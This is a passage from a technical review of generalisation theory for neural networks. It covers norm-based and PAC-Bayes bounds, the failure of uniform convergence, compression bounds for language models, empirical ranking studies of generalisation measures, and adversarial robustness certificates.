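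The result depends on the training settings. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as the training set grew, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches raised the bounds by a factor of about 100, while the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the noisier updates from small batches move the weights further from their initial values.

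Moving the centre of the ball of allowed weights away from the starting weights would not keep the ball small as the number of training examples, m, grows. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on two independent samples, and the distance between the two trained networks also grew with m. Yet every network on the straight line between them had the same test error as the endpoints.

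A bound that counts weights has a fixed numerator, so it at least falls like 1/√m as the number of training examples, m, grows. A norm-based bound replaces the count with norms that themselves depend on m. This dependence is easy to overlook because the norms appear in the formula as if they were constants.

### A classifier that gets its mirror image wrong

The bounds in the previous sections rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that, on a typical data set, the training error is close to the true error for every function in a class at once. Limiting the norm shrinks the class, which tightens the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink the class as far as possible, keeping only the functions that the training algorithm produces on typical data sets. They prove that the bound can still be useless even when every function in this class generalises well.

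Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than m. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part is independent of the label and Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32.

All weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase the product of label and output on every example. This step sets the signal weights to 2m·u and the noise weights to the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

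On any input, the signal weights add 2m·u · 2u = 4 to the label times the output, which pushes the output towards the right answer. What the noise weights add depends on the input. The figures below use D = 1,024m for illustration.

| Input | From signal weights | From noise weights | Label × output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
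| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

On new examples, the noise contribution has a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier gets about one in 30,000 wrong. On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise, which adds its squared length, 32, to the noise contribution.

Reversing the sign of the noise part of every training example, while keeping the signal and label unchanged, gives a "bad" data set. The classifier gets every example in it wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so the bad data set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

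This makes any uniform convergence bound nearly vacuous. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may fail on a fraction δ of all possible data sets, but the excluded data sets must be the same for every function in the class. A random training set is excluded with probability at most δ, and so is its reversed copy. If δ is at most 1/4, then neither is excluded in at least half of all draws. In almost all of those draws, the classifier learned from the original has a true error of at most a small ε and a 100% error on the reversed copy. The bound must be at least as large as that difference, so it can't be smaller than 1 − ε.

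The norm-based bound of the first section fails in the same way. The weight vector has a length of about 6√m, the inputs have a length of about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36, so the middle term, 2BR/(γ√m), is about 1.9 whatever the size of the training set. The theorem also rules out every other way of describing the class. Setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with very few weights and a good bound, but in this example no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

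Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained in the ordinary way. The task was to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples, and its test error fell like m^(−0.5), where m is the number of training examples. They then built the bad data set by moving each training point to the other sphere and flipping its label. The network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points. They showed this misclassification by experiment and did not prove it.

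They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions near the training points. A random test point almost never lands in a distortion, but a uniform bound has to allow for all of them.

The theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes, are two-sided in effect. They do not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their result also does not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that theorem is about learning problems as a whole, and uniform convergence can still fail to explain why a particular algorithm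 succeeds on a particular distribution.

### Replies that change the assumptions

The impossibility proof assumes that the bound applies directly to the learned classifier. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, drop this assumption. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor that stays close to the learned one but depends less on the details of the training data. The generalisation gap of the learned predictor is then the sum of three parts:

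- its true error minus the surrogate's true error
- the surrogate's own generalisation gap
- the surrogate's training error minus the learned predictor's training error.

Uniform convergence has to handle only the surrogate's own gap. The other two parts need separate arguments.

Negrea and colleagues' version of the bad data set uses inputs of 2d bits. The classifier is wrong only on the exact opposites of training inputs, where every bit is flipped. With m examples its true error is at most m/2^(2d), which is tiny, but it misclassifies almost all of the data set of opposites. To build the surrogate, they redraw the first k bits of every training input at random and average over the resulting classifiers, so the surrogate no longer encodes exactly where the opposites are. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, their bound on the expected gap is about 1.4% if k is 20, but about 1,500% if k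 is 10, which is vacuous.

Negrea and colleagues treat linear regression in a similar way. The learned predictor is the shortest weight vector that fits all the noisy labels exactly, and the surrogate is the shortest one that fits the same labels without the noise. After Alexander Tsigler found an error in an earlier version, they restricted the published result to the conditions under which Bartlett, Long and others had already proved that such a predictor does well.

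Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, change a different assumption. They keep the learned predictor but require the bound to hold only for functions with zero training error on the given data set. This removes the contradiction in the linear example, because the classifier learned from the original data has 100% training error on the reversed copy and the bound does not apply to it there.

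Their subject is benign overfitting, in which a predictor fits noisy labels exactly and still comes close to the lowest possible error on new data. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, let T be the average squared length of an input. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits the m training labels exactly has a mean squared error on new data of at most

(1 + a small term) · B²T/m.

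This is essentially the square of BR/√m, the Rademacher complexity from the first section, with almost nothing lost in the constant. The constant matters because the labels contain noise of variance σ², and no predictor can have a squared error below σ². If w* is the true weight vector, the shortest vector that fits the data has a length of about ‖w*‖ + σ√(m/T), under conditions on the inputs. Substituting this for B gives

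(σ + ‖w*‖·√(T/m))²,

which approaches σ² as m grows, if T/m shrinks to zero. A bound with an extra factor of 2 would approach 2σ² and miss the point.

If T stays fixed, the solution's norm grows like √m, much as Nagarajan and Kolter found, because the weights have to fit the noise in more and more labels. This growth doesn't spoil the bound, because its contribution converges to σ², the unavoidable error. A growing norm therefore doesn't always mean that a norm-based bound has failed, but the bound is informative only if its constant is nearly exact.

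The inputs must have few strong directions and many more weak directions than there are training examples, so that the noise can spread thinly over the weak ones. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold more widely but leave deep networks as an open challenge.

The two replies support different conclusions. Koehler and colleagues object that the surrogate argument neither shows that low norm is the reason for good generalisation nor predicts how other low-norm solutions would perform. Their own bound does both, but only for linear models. The surrogate method is more general, but it requires finding a suitable surrogate for each problem, and neither paper supplies one for a trained image classifier.

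### Bounds that use only the data and the learned function

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues study the limits of all bounds whose values depend only on the training set and the learned function, whether or not they are proved by uniform convergence. They argue that this includes bounds based on spectral norms, path norms and margins. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution.

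They prove that no such bound is uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting, where many functions in the class fit the training data but disagree elsewhere. The proof compares two situations that look identical. In an example with 1,000 images, the class contains functions that label them in every possible way. The true labelling is chosen at random, and the algorithm receives 500 training examples.

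In one situation, the algorithm happens to be biased towards the true labelling and outputs it, so its error is zero. In the other, the algorithm outputs a random labelling that agrees with the training examples. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, and since at least 500 images are unseen, its error is about 25% or more. The true labelling was also a random one that agrees with the training examples, so the training set and the learned function have the same joint distribution in both situations.

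Any estimate calculated from that pair must also behave the same way in both situations, so it can't be close to zero in one and close to 25% in the other. The best compromise, 12.5%, is off by 12.5 percentage points in each. In general, if the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 examples, every estimate is off by about 1/8 or more roughly half the time in at least one situation. A valid upper bound has to cover the bad situation, so it must be loose in the good one.

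Gastpar and colleagues show that knowing the training algorithm helps separate these two situations only to a limited extent. SGD may tend to find functions that suit real data, and a bound could use that tendency. But suppose an algorithm learns one group of functions well. In an overparameterised setting no algorithm can learn every function, so it must do badly on some others. If data sets from the two groups often look alike, even someone who knows the whole algorithm can't tell from the data whether it has succeeded or failed.

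The numerical example uses linear functions modulo 11, which give 11 possible labels. Any two of these functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learned function is either perfect or wrong about 91% of the time. For algorithms with a built-in preference for some of these functions, no estimate has more than about a 0.6 probability of being within 0.45 of the true error. Picking one of the two possible errors with equal probability succeeds half the time. With two labels, the same functions are parities, which check whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Neural networks can represent parities, and some special architectures can learn a suitable subset of them with SGD.

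The theorems average over labellings, and nearly all labellings of a set of photographs are meaningless. A bound can be loose on those and still be tight for photographs labelled by what they contain, so the theorems do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. This is why Lei and Xie's bound for small two-layer networks, which stayed below 1 on two easy tasks, is consistent with the theorems. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised networks state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. They acknowledge that other researchers may not regard uniform tightness as important.

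### Informative bounds from noise and compression

Some bounds do give informative numbers for large networks, but they measure something other than a norm and usually apply to an altered version of the trained network. Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound of 2017 was, according to Gastpar and colleagues, the first to be non-vacuous in some realistic overparameterised settings. The spectral PAC-Bayes bound in an earlier section chose its noise from worst-case norms. Dziugaite and Roy instead optimised the noisy network itself to make the bound small. For a network that draws fresh random weights each time, a standard PAC-Bayes bound on the gap is

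√((KL + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))),

where KL is again the divergence from the prior. With 50,000 examples and δ at 1%, a gap below 10 percentage points requires a KL divergence below about 985.

Distance from initialisation still matters here, but relative to how much noise the network can tolerate. In their survey of earlier work, Nagarajan and Kolter list this bound as non-vacuous on MNIST, but note that it holds for an optimised, randomised network and not for the one that SGD produced. They suspect that changing the network this way helps by suppressing the tiny distortions near the training points. The noisy network would then serve a similar purpose to the surrogate of Negrea and colleagues.

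Compression bounds measure how many bits it takes to write the network down. If a network takes k bits in a code fixed before training, then with probability at least 1 − δ its generalisation gap is at most

√((k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With 50,000 examples, this stays below 1 only if k is less than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1.6 million weights. At 32 bits each, they would give a bound of about 1,900%, so the network must be heavily compressed. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes to obtain a non-vacuous bound on ImageNet, where the path-norm bound for ResNet-18 exceeded 10²⁹. Their bound also applies to a compressed and randomised network.

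The later paper *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) compresses the difference between a language model's random starting weights and its trained ones, which amounts to measuring distance from initialisation in bits. It combines training in a low-dimensional subspace with nonlinear compression, and gives non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million weights. Larger models had better bounds, although a bound based only on the number of weights would get worse with size.

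However, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the compression in that work damaged the models so badly that they produced ungrammatical text, so their bounds revealed little about better models. Part of the difficulty was that each document counted as one example, which kept m small. The 2024 paper instead counts tokens, the words or word fragments that the model predicts one at a time. The much larger m allows milder compression, and the paper reports non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

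Another option is to keep the model fixed and bound only what someone has adjusted. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) does this for prompts, the instructions given to a language model. A prompt is far shorter than a list of weights, but 50 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 still take some 780 bits, so with 1,000 examples the bound allows a gap of about 52%. The paper therefore uses more informative priors, which can reduce the number of bits if they assign more probability to the kind of prompt that training tends to find.

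*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its measure on a dictionary of features instead of the weights. Its bounds limit the average loss per token, measured in bits, and the baseline is the loss from assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary.

| Model | Random guessing | Bound, calibration sample of 200,000 | Bound, calibration sample of 32,000 |
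|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 14.84 | 20.11 (vacuous) |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 13.60 | 15.42 |

A model that guessed evenly among about 29,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 14.84 bits. For Gemma-2B, the better bound corresponds to guessing among about 12,000 tokens out of 256,000. These bounds are non-vacuous by the paper's definition, but a model with a loss as high as they allow would be useless for writing text.

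## Experiments on whether the norms track test error

Even a vacuous bound might rank networks correctly by their generalisation gaps, and the impossibility results in the previous section do not rule this out for ordinary image classifiers. Researchers have tested this by training many networks, computing each measure for all of them, and comparing the measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by generalisation gap.

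### How a ranking study works

The best-known study of this kind is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019). They varied seven hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. Five concern training: batch size, learning rate (the size of each step), optimiser, weight decay strength, and dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each step. The other two are the network's depth and width. Three values for each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and Jiang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every one. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

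Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. If they had used a fixed number of passes through the data, some networks would have fitted the training set more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap. A common stopping point also makes the margins, and so the norms, more comparable. Fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach the target, and these were left out.

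To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau. Take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. Then

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

Suppose three networks have generalisation gaps of 5, 8 and 12 percentage points, and a measure gives them the values 40, 30 and 90. The measure puts the first and second networks in the wrong order but orders the other two pairs correctly, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2.

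A measure can have a high tau just by tracking a single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ordered their networks by depth, and randomly within each depth, would have a tau of 0.362. They therefore added a second score, Ψ, that varies one hyperparameter at a time. For depth, they fixed the other six settings, calculated tau for the three networks that differ only in depth, and averaged the result over all 729 combinations of the other settings. They did the same for each of the other hyperparameters, and Ψ is the average of the seven results. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

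### Results for 2,187 networks

The table gives the results for four norm measures and for the best measure of sharpness. Sharpness is how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. The version in the table is the inverse of the size of the largest change, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at 10% or less even in the worst direction.

| Measure | Overall tau | Pairs in the right order | Ψ | Depth only | Dropout only |
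|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 23% | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.263 | 37% | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 54% | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 74% | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |

The spectral bound is similar to the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues, with the starting weights as reference matrices. It did much worse than guessing, and its score was negative for all seven hyperparameters. The parameter norm, the length of the vector of all the weights, did little better than guessing. The path norm was the only one of the four with a positive score for all seven hyperparameters.

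Even a very good measure would not reach 1, because many of the networks have similar gaps. Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and this ranking had a tau of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487. The best sharpness measure had a slightly higher Ψ than this noisy ranking. The path norm's Ψ of 0.311 depends heavily on its depth score. The average of its other six scores is about 0.21.

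### Depth, dropout and the negative signs

Deeper networks generalised better in this study. The number of weights, which rises with depth, scored −0.909 when only depth varied, so the deeper of two networks had the smaller gap about 95% of the time. The spectral bound scored −0.908. An extra layer usually raises the product of spectral norms, whether or not the network's function becomes more complex. The path norm scored 0.934, so it usually fell as layers were added.

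Dropout had a similar effect on the norms for a different reason. More dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but tended to increase the spectral bound, the parameter norm and the distance from initialisation. Jiang and colleagues found this surprising, since a larger norm should allow more overfitting. One plausible explanation is that a network with missing units takes longer to reach the same training loss, so its weights move further from their initial values.

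The distance from initialisation also had the wrong sign for the learning rate (−0.718) and weight decay (−0.669). The correlation was still negative when Jiang and colleagues looked only at networks trained without weight decay, so the failure can't be caused only by weight decay pulling the weights towards zero and away from their starting values. Using zero matrices instead of the starting weights as the references in the spectral bound improved the bound's score, though it remained negative.

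A measure that consistently ranks networks in the wrong order still contains information about their generalisation gaps. Jiang and colleagues tested for this information with conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the order of two networks' norms helps predict the order of their gaps once the values of certain hyperparameters are known. The score runs from 0 to 1, and they recorded the lowest value over all choices of up to two hyperparameters. The spectral bound scored 0.036, the highest of the norm measures they reported, because this test ignores the direction of the relationship. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054. Most of the information in the spectral bound was about depth, since its score fell from around 0.22 to 0.08 when the depth was known.

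These results are consistent with the theorems, because a bound can hold for every network and still rank the networks badly. Suppose one network has a bound of 10⁸ and a generalisation gap of 10 percentage points, and another has a bound of 10⁶ and a gap of 20 points. Both bounds hold, but the network with the smaller bound has the larger gap. The negative correlations are evidence against the further claim that some of these networks generalised better than others because their product of norms was smaller.

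### Failures that an average hides

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should account for every change within its intended scope, so a measure's worst case matters more than its average. An average over thousands of comparisons can look good even if the measure always fails for one particular change.

They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect: the learning rate, the width, the depth, the size of the training set, or the dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). For each setting they trained ten networks from different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs per comparison. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order, and the robust sign-error is the highest sign-error over all comparisons. If a measure orders every pair correctly in nine comparisons and every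 pair incorrectly in the tenth, its average sign-error is 10% but its robust sign-error is 100%.

Dziugaite and colleagues also dropped pairs of networks whose test errors differed by no more than the noise expected from a finite test set, and they gave more weight to larger differences. This mattered most for width, where only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained because making these networks wider hardly changed their error. Jiang and colleagues had no such filter, so their scores for width may partly reflect noise.

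All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 100%. For each measure, there was at least one change of setting for which it ordered every pair of networks wrongly. The results differed by hyperparameter:

- **Learning rate:** norm-based measures did better than the others.
- **Training set size:** most measures correctly fell as the training set grew, but some based on Frobenius norms rose in certain cases, mostly for shallow, narrow networks. This is the growth with sample size that Nagarajan and Kolter reported.
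- **Depth:** most measures failed in many comparisons, although a few derived from PAC-Bayes bounds did well in some of them.
- **Width:** every measure had a robust sign-error close to 100%, even after the noise filter.

On average, the path norm did well and the spectral measures did badly, as in the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues. More importantly, the two studies disagree about depth. When only depth changed on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance, but depth had given the path norm its highest score by far in the earlier study. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout while theirs did not, and that the two studies covered different ranges of settings. The path norm's success with depth may therefore be specific to one family of networks.

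The robust sign-error is a strict test because a single bad comparison gives a measure an error of 100%. Dziugaite and colleagues use it mainly to find where a measure fails. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly robust over 90% of the comparisons. They don't require a measure to work under every conceivable change, and they use a linear classifier to explain why.

A support vector machine picks the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If the inputs have length at most R and there are m training examples, the error on new data is at most of order R²‖w‖²/m, up to logarithmic factors. The norm can therefore explain why the classifier generalises with many more weights than examples. But rescaling w after training changes the bound without changing the predictions, so the norm here is an effect of the data and the training method, and it predicts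 the error only if it isn't altered after training. A norm can be a useful predictor in this way without causing good generalisation.

### Changing the optimiser

If the norm is an effect of the training method, changing the method might change the norm without changing the test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found large changes of this kind. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and computed the L2 path norm divided by √m, where m is the number of training images.

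| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm divided by √m |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts at about 10⁵ for the smallest training sets, then falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | close to 10⁻¹, with rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | between 10⁵ and 10⁶ at first, then falls by four orders of magnitude |

SGD with momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one, and Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Switching between them at the same learning rate changed the path norm by about six orders of magnitude but, according to Zhang and Louis, barely affected the test error. The same was true of reducing Adam's learning rate to a tenth. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove these differences.

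Using a learning rate of 0.01 for both optimisers doesn't fully isolate the effect of the optimiser, because 0.01 is high for Adam. At 0.001, Adam's norms for small training sets were much closer to SGD's. This makes the change in the norm less surprising, but it doesn't make the norm a better predictor of test error, because the test errors were similar even when the norms differed.

The path norm's response to corrupted labels also depended on the learning rate. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images in two classes and randomised a growing share of the labels. As the labels became noisier, the path norm fell with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1. The higher norms that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found for random labels in 2017 may therefore appear only with certain training settings.

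After the network had fitted all of its training labels, the path norm declined slowly with SGD. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it kept rising, although the test error stayed on a similar scale.

Optimisers affect generalisation, and Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should respond when the learned function changes in a way that matters. They object to measures that change by several orders of magnitude while the test error stays nearly the same.

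### An explanation from linear regression

In linear regression, a simpler case, the choice of solution affects how a norm changes with the amount of data. When many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, different training methods select different ones. Suppose that training selects the solution with the smallest ℓ_p norm, (Σ|wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), for some p above 1 and at most 2, and that we measure this solution with another norm, ℓ_r. Zhang and Louis report from their related work that, as examples are added, the measured norm changes in one direction if r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is above it.

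For the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the magnitudes, r = 1. If training selects the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, then p = 2 and the threshold is 2, so the ℓ₁ norm keeps changing in one direction. If training instead corresponds to a smaller p, such as 1.25, the threshold is 0.5 and the norm levels off. The curves have different shapes even though the data and the formula for the norm are the same.

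Zhang and Louis found the same two patterns in diagonal linear networks, a simple kind of network in which they could adjust which solutions training prefers. They suggest that switching optimisers has a similar effect in deep networks by changing which of the many possible solutions training selects. For ResNet-50 this explanation is still an analogy, since nobody has derived which norm, if any, Adam or SGD minimises in such a network.

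### Larger weights, same function

In some networks, training can provably change the norm of the weights without changing the function. Many modern architectures contain normalisation layers, which divide the outputs of the previous layer by their typical size. If such a layer follows every layer of trainable weights, multiplying all of those weights by a positive number c leaves the function unchanged, and the network is called scale-invariant. Its loss is the same at weights w and cw, so the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w.

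Consider gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ. Each step replaces the weights w by

(1 − λη)·w − η·g(w),

where g(w) is the gradient of the loss. Let α = 1 − λη, a number slightly below 1, and imagine a second run whose weights after t steps are those of the first run divided by α^t. Substituting these weights into the update shows that the second run follows the rule

new weights = old weights − η · α^(−(2t−1)) · g(old weights).

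The second run therefore has no weight decay and a learning rate that grows exponentially. After every step it computes the same function as the first run, but its weights are larger. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005 in the first run, the second run's weights are about 148 times as large after 100,000 steps, so a product of ten layer norms is about 5 × 10²¹ times as large. Dividing by the margin doesn't remove this difference, because the two networks have the same outputs and so the same margins.

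Zhang and Louis proved a more general version that includes momentum and covers a range of α values. They then trained a scale-invariant network on MNIST with different rates of growth. The path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, but the test error hardly changed.

The proof rules out any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights in such networks, but a more careful calculation could avoid this problem in common cases. For example, batch normalisation divides by averages that are fixed once training ends, so merging it with the preceding weights before computing a norm cancels the extra growth. Differences between optimisers would remain if they select different functions.

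### A bound based on functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis prefer a measure that does not use the trained weights at all. It comes from a 2020 paper by Valle-Pérez and Louis. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights fits every training label. For a task with two classes, the bound is

−ln(1 − error) < (ln(1/P) + ln m + ln(1/δ₁) + ln(1/δ₂)) / (m − 1).

The bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, with probability proportional to how often random weights produce it. The failure probabilities δ₁ and δ₂ cover the draw of the data and the draw of the function, respectively. If there are 10,000 examples, P is e^(−1000) and both failure probabilities are 1%, the right-hand side is about 0.102, so the error is below 9.7%. The bound depends on P only through its logarithm, so it can be informative even when P is extremely small.

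The idea is that an architecture suits a task if random weights are relatively likely to produce functions that fit it. In the experiments, the bound increased with label noise and gave the right order of difficulty for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. When they applied the same shuffle to all training and test images, a fully connected network still had a test error of about 3%, and the bound stayed at 14.2%. When they shuffled the training and test images differently, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%.

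The bound can't explain why one optimiser generalises better than another, because it depends only on the architecture and the training data. By construction, it stays the same when the optimiser changes, as a count of the weights does. Zhang and Louis accept that this stability alone doesn't make a good measure. To estimate P, they treat the network as infinitely wide, which lets them model the random functions as a Gaussian process. Like the fixed kernel of lazy training, this approximation leaves out feature learning. Another limitation is that the bound applies to a randomly drawn function, which may differ from the one that SGD finds.

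### Corrupted images and the missing transformers

All of these comparisons used test images of the same kind as the training images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated the ranking test under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the task stays the same. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the original test images, corrupted versions, and sequences of images with small perturbations. Norm-based bounds give no guarantee for the altered images, because these don't come from the same distribution as the training data.

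The table shows Ψ averaged over the three architectures. For the altered images, the gap is accuracy on clean training images minus accuracy on altered test images.

| Measure | Clean images | Corrupted images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Parameter norm | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
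| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Sharpness times distance from initialisation | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Nakai and colleagues call the fourth measure a path norm, but for these networks they calculate it as the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms. This sum ranks the networks in the same order as the product of those norms, so the result is not a test of the true path norm.

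The norms were poor predictors on all three kinds of image. Their scores on clean images were mostly closer to zero than those in the study by Jiang and colleagues. The two sets are not directly comparable, because Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data instead of to a fixed loss, and varied depth in only one of the three architectures. When only weight decay varied, the distance from initialisation scored +0.13 on clean images, compared with −0.669 in the earlier study.

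Nakai and colleagues also tested whether a measure could help choose a network. From each group of candidates, they picked the network that ranked best on the measure and recorded where its gap on altered images fell between the smallest in the group (0) and the largest (1). Sharpness times distance from initialisation scored 0.132 on average, and sharpness alone scored 0.144, so including the distance made little difference. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, which measures how steep the loss is near the training images, scored 0.135. Choosing at random scored 0.394.

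Picking the network with the best accuracy on clean images held back from training scored 0.178. Its uncertainty range overlapped with those of the leading measures, so their advantage over this ordinary check is uncertain. The analysis also covered only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit that Nakai and colleagues had not fixed in advance. A small gap also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a network can do about equally badly on training and test images.

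None of the four studies trained a transformer, and their main experiments used image classifiers without attention. Nakai and colleagues say their results are not evidence about transformers. These correlations therefore can't show whether any of the norms would rank language models correctly.

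## What theory says about norms and adversarial robustness

Spectral norms and path norms bound how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A network needs such a bound to withstand adversarial inputs, so these norms might be informative about robustness even where they rank networks poorly by test error.

### Certified radii

As the first section showed, a network with Lipschitz constant Λ and margin γ keeps the same answer under every input change shorter than γ/Λ, a length called the certified radius. With more than two classes, the difference between two scores can change by up to √2·Λ per unit of input change, so the radius shrinks to γ/(√2·Λ).

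With a threshold of 0.7, the two-unit network has a margin of 0.9 at the input (1, 0). Dividing this margin by the true Lipschitz constant, 1.79, certifies a radius of 0.50. Dividing by the product of spectral norms, 5.14, certifies only 0.175, and rescaling the first unit by 10 reduces this to 0.018. The radius of 0.50 is exact, because moving the input to (0.55, −0.225), a distance of 0.50, lowers the output to 0.7. The rescaled network withstands the same changes, so its large norm doesn't make it fragile.

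Even the true Lipschitz constant can give a certified radius that is smaller than necessary, because it is the network's steepest slope over all inputs. At the input (1, −1), the first unit is off and the output is 1. With a threshold of 0.1, the certified radius is again 0.50, but the output can't fall to 0.1 until x₁ falls to 0.1, which takes a change of 0.9.

Gonon and colleagues show that the path norm bounds the Lipschitz constant in the max norm, so it gives certificates against changes measured in that norm. In the first example, it certifies that the answer stays the same under any change of less than 0.9/2.4 = 0.375 in each coordinate, however the units are scaled. For large networks this certificate is useless. Even at its largest margin, the ResNet-18 in the path-norm section is certified only against changes of about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ per coordinate.

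Converting between the two kinds of certificate weakens the guarantee considerably in high dimensions. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by t produces a change of Euclidean length 28t, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers simultaneous changes of only 0.018 per pixel.

### Bounds on robust error

A certificate applies to one input. Predicting how often new inputs will be safe requires a bound on the robust error, the share of inputs for which some permitted change causes a mistake. The robust generalisation gap is the robust error on new data minus the robust error on the training data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a large gap in a ResNet that Madry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images altered at each step to raise the loss. Under attack, the network correctly classified about 96% of the training images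 but only 47% of the test images.

The textbook margin bound already gives one guarantee. Suppose that every function in the class F has a Lipschitz constant of at most Λ, and that the adversary can make changes of length at most ε. An input with margin above Λε is safe, so shifting the margin level in the bound gives

robust error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most Λε + γ, plus (2/γ) · Rad(F) and the usual small term.

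This guarantee depends on the worst-case slope. If Λ is the spectral product, 5.14, and ε is 0.5, training examples need margins above 2.57, but they would need margins above only 0.9 if Λ were the two-unit network's true constant.

Yin and colleagues instead include the adversary in the definition of Rademacher complexity. They replace the score y·f(x) with its lowest value over all permitted changes to x, and measure how well these lowest values can match random signs. The result, called adversarial Rademacher complexity, takes the place of Rad(F) in a bound on the robust generalisation gap.

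For a linear classifier the lowest value has a simple formula. If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε, the best attack moves each one against the sign of its weight, which leaves

y·(w·x) − ε·‖w‖₁,

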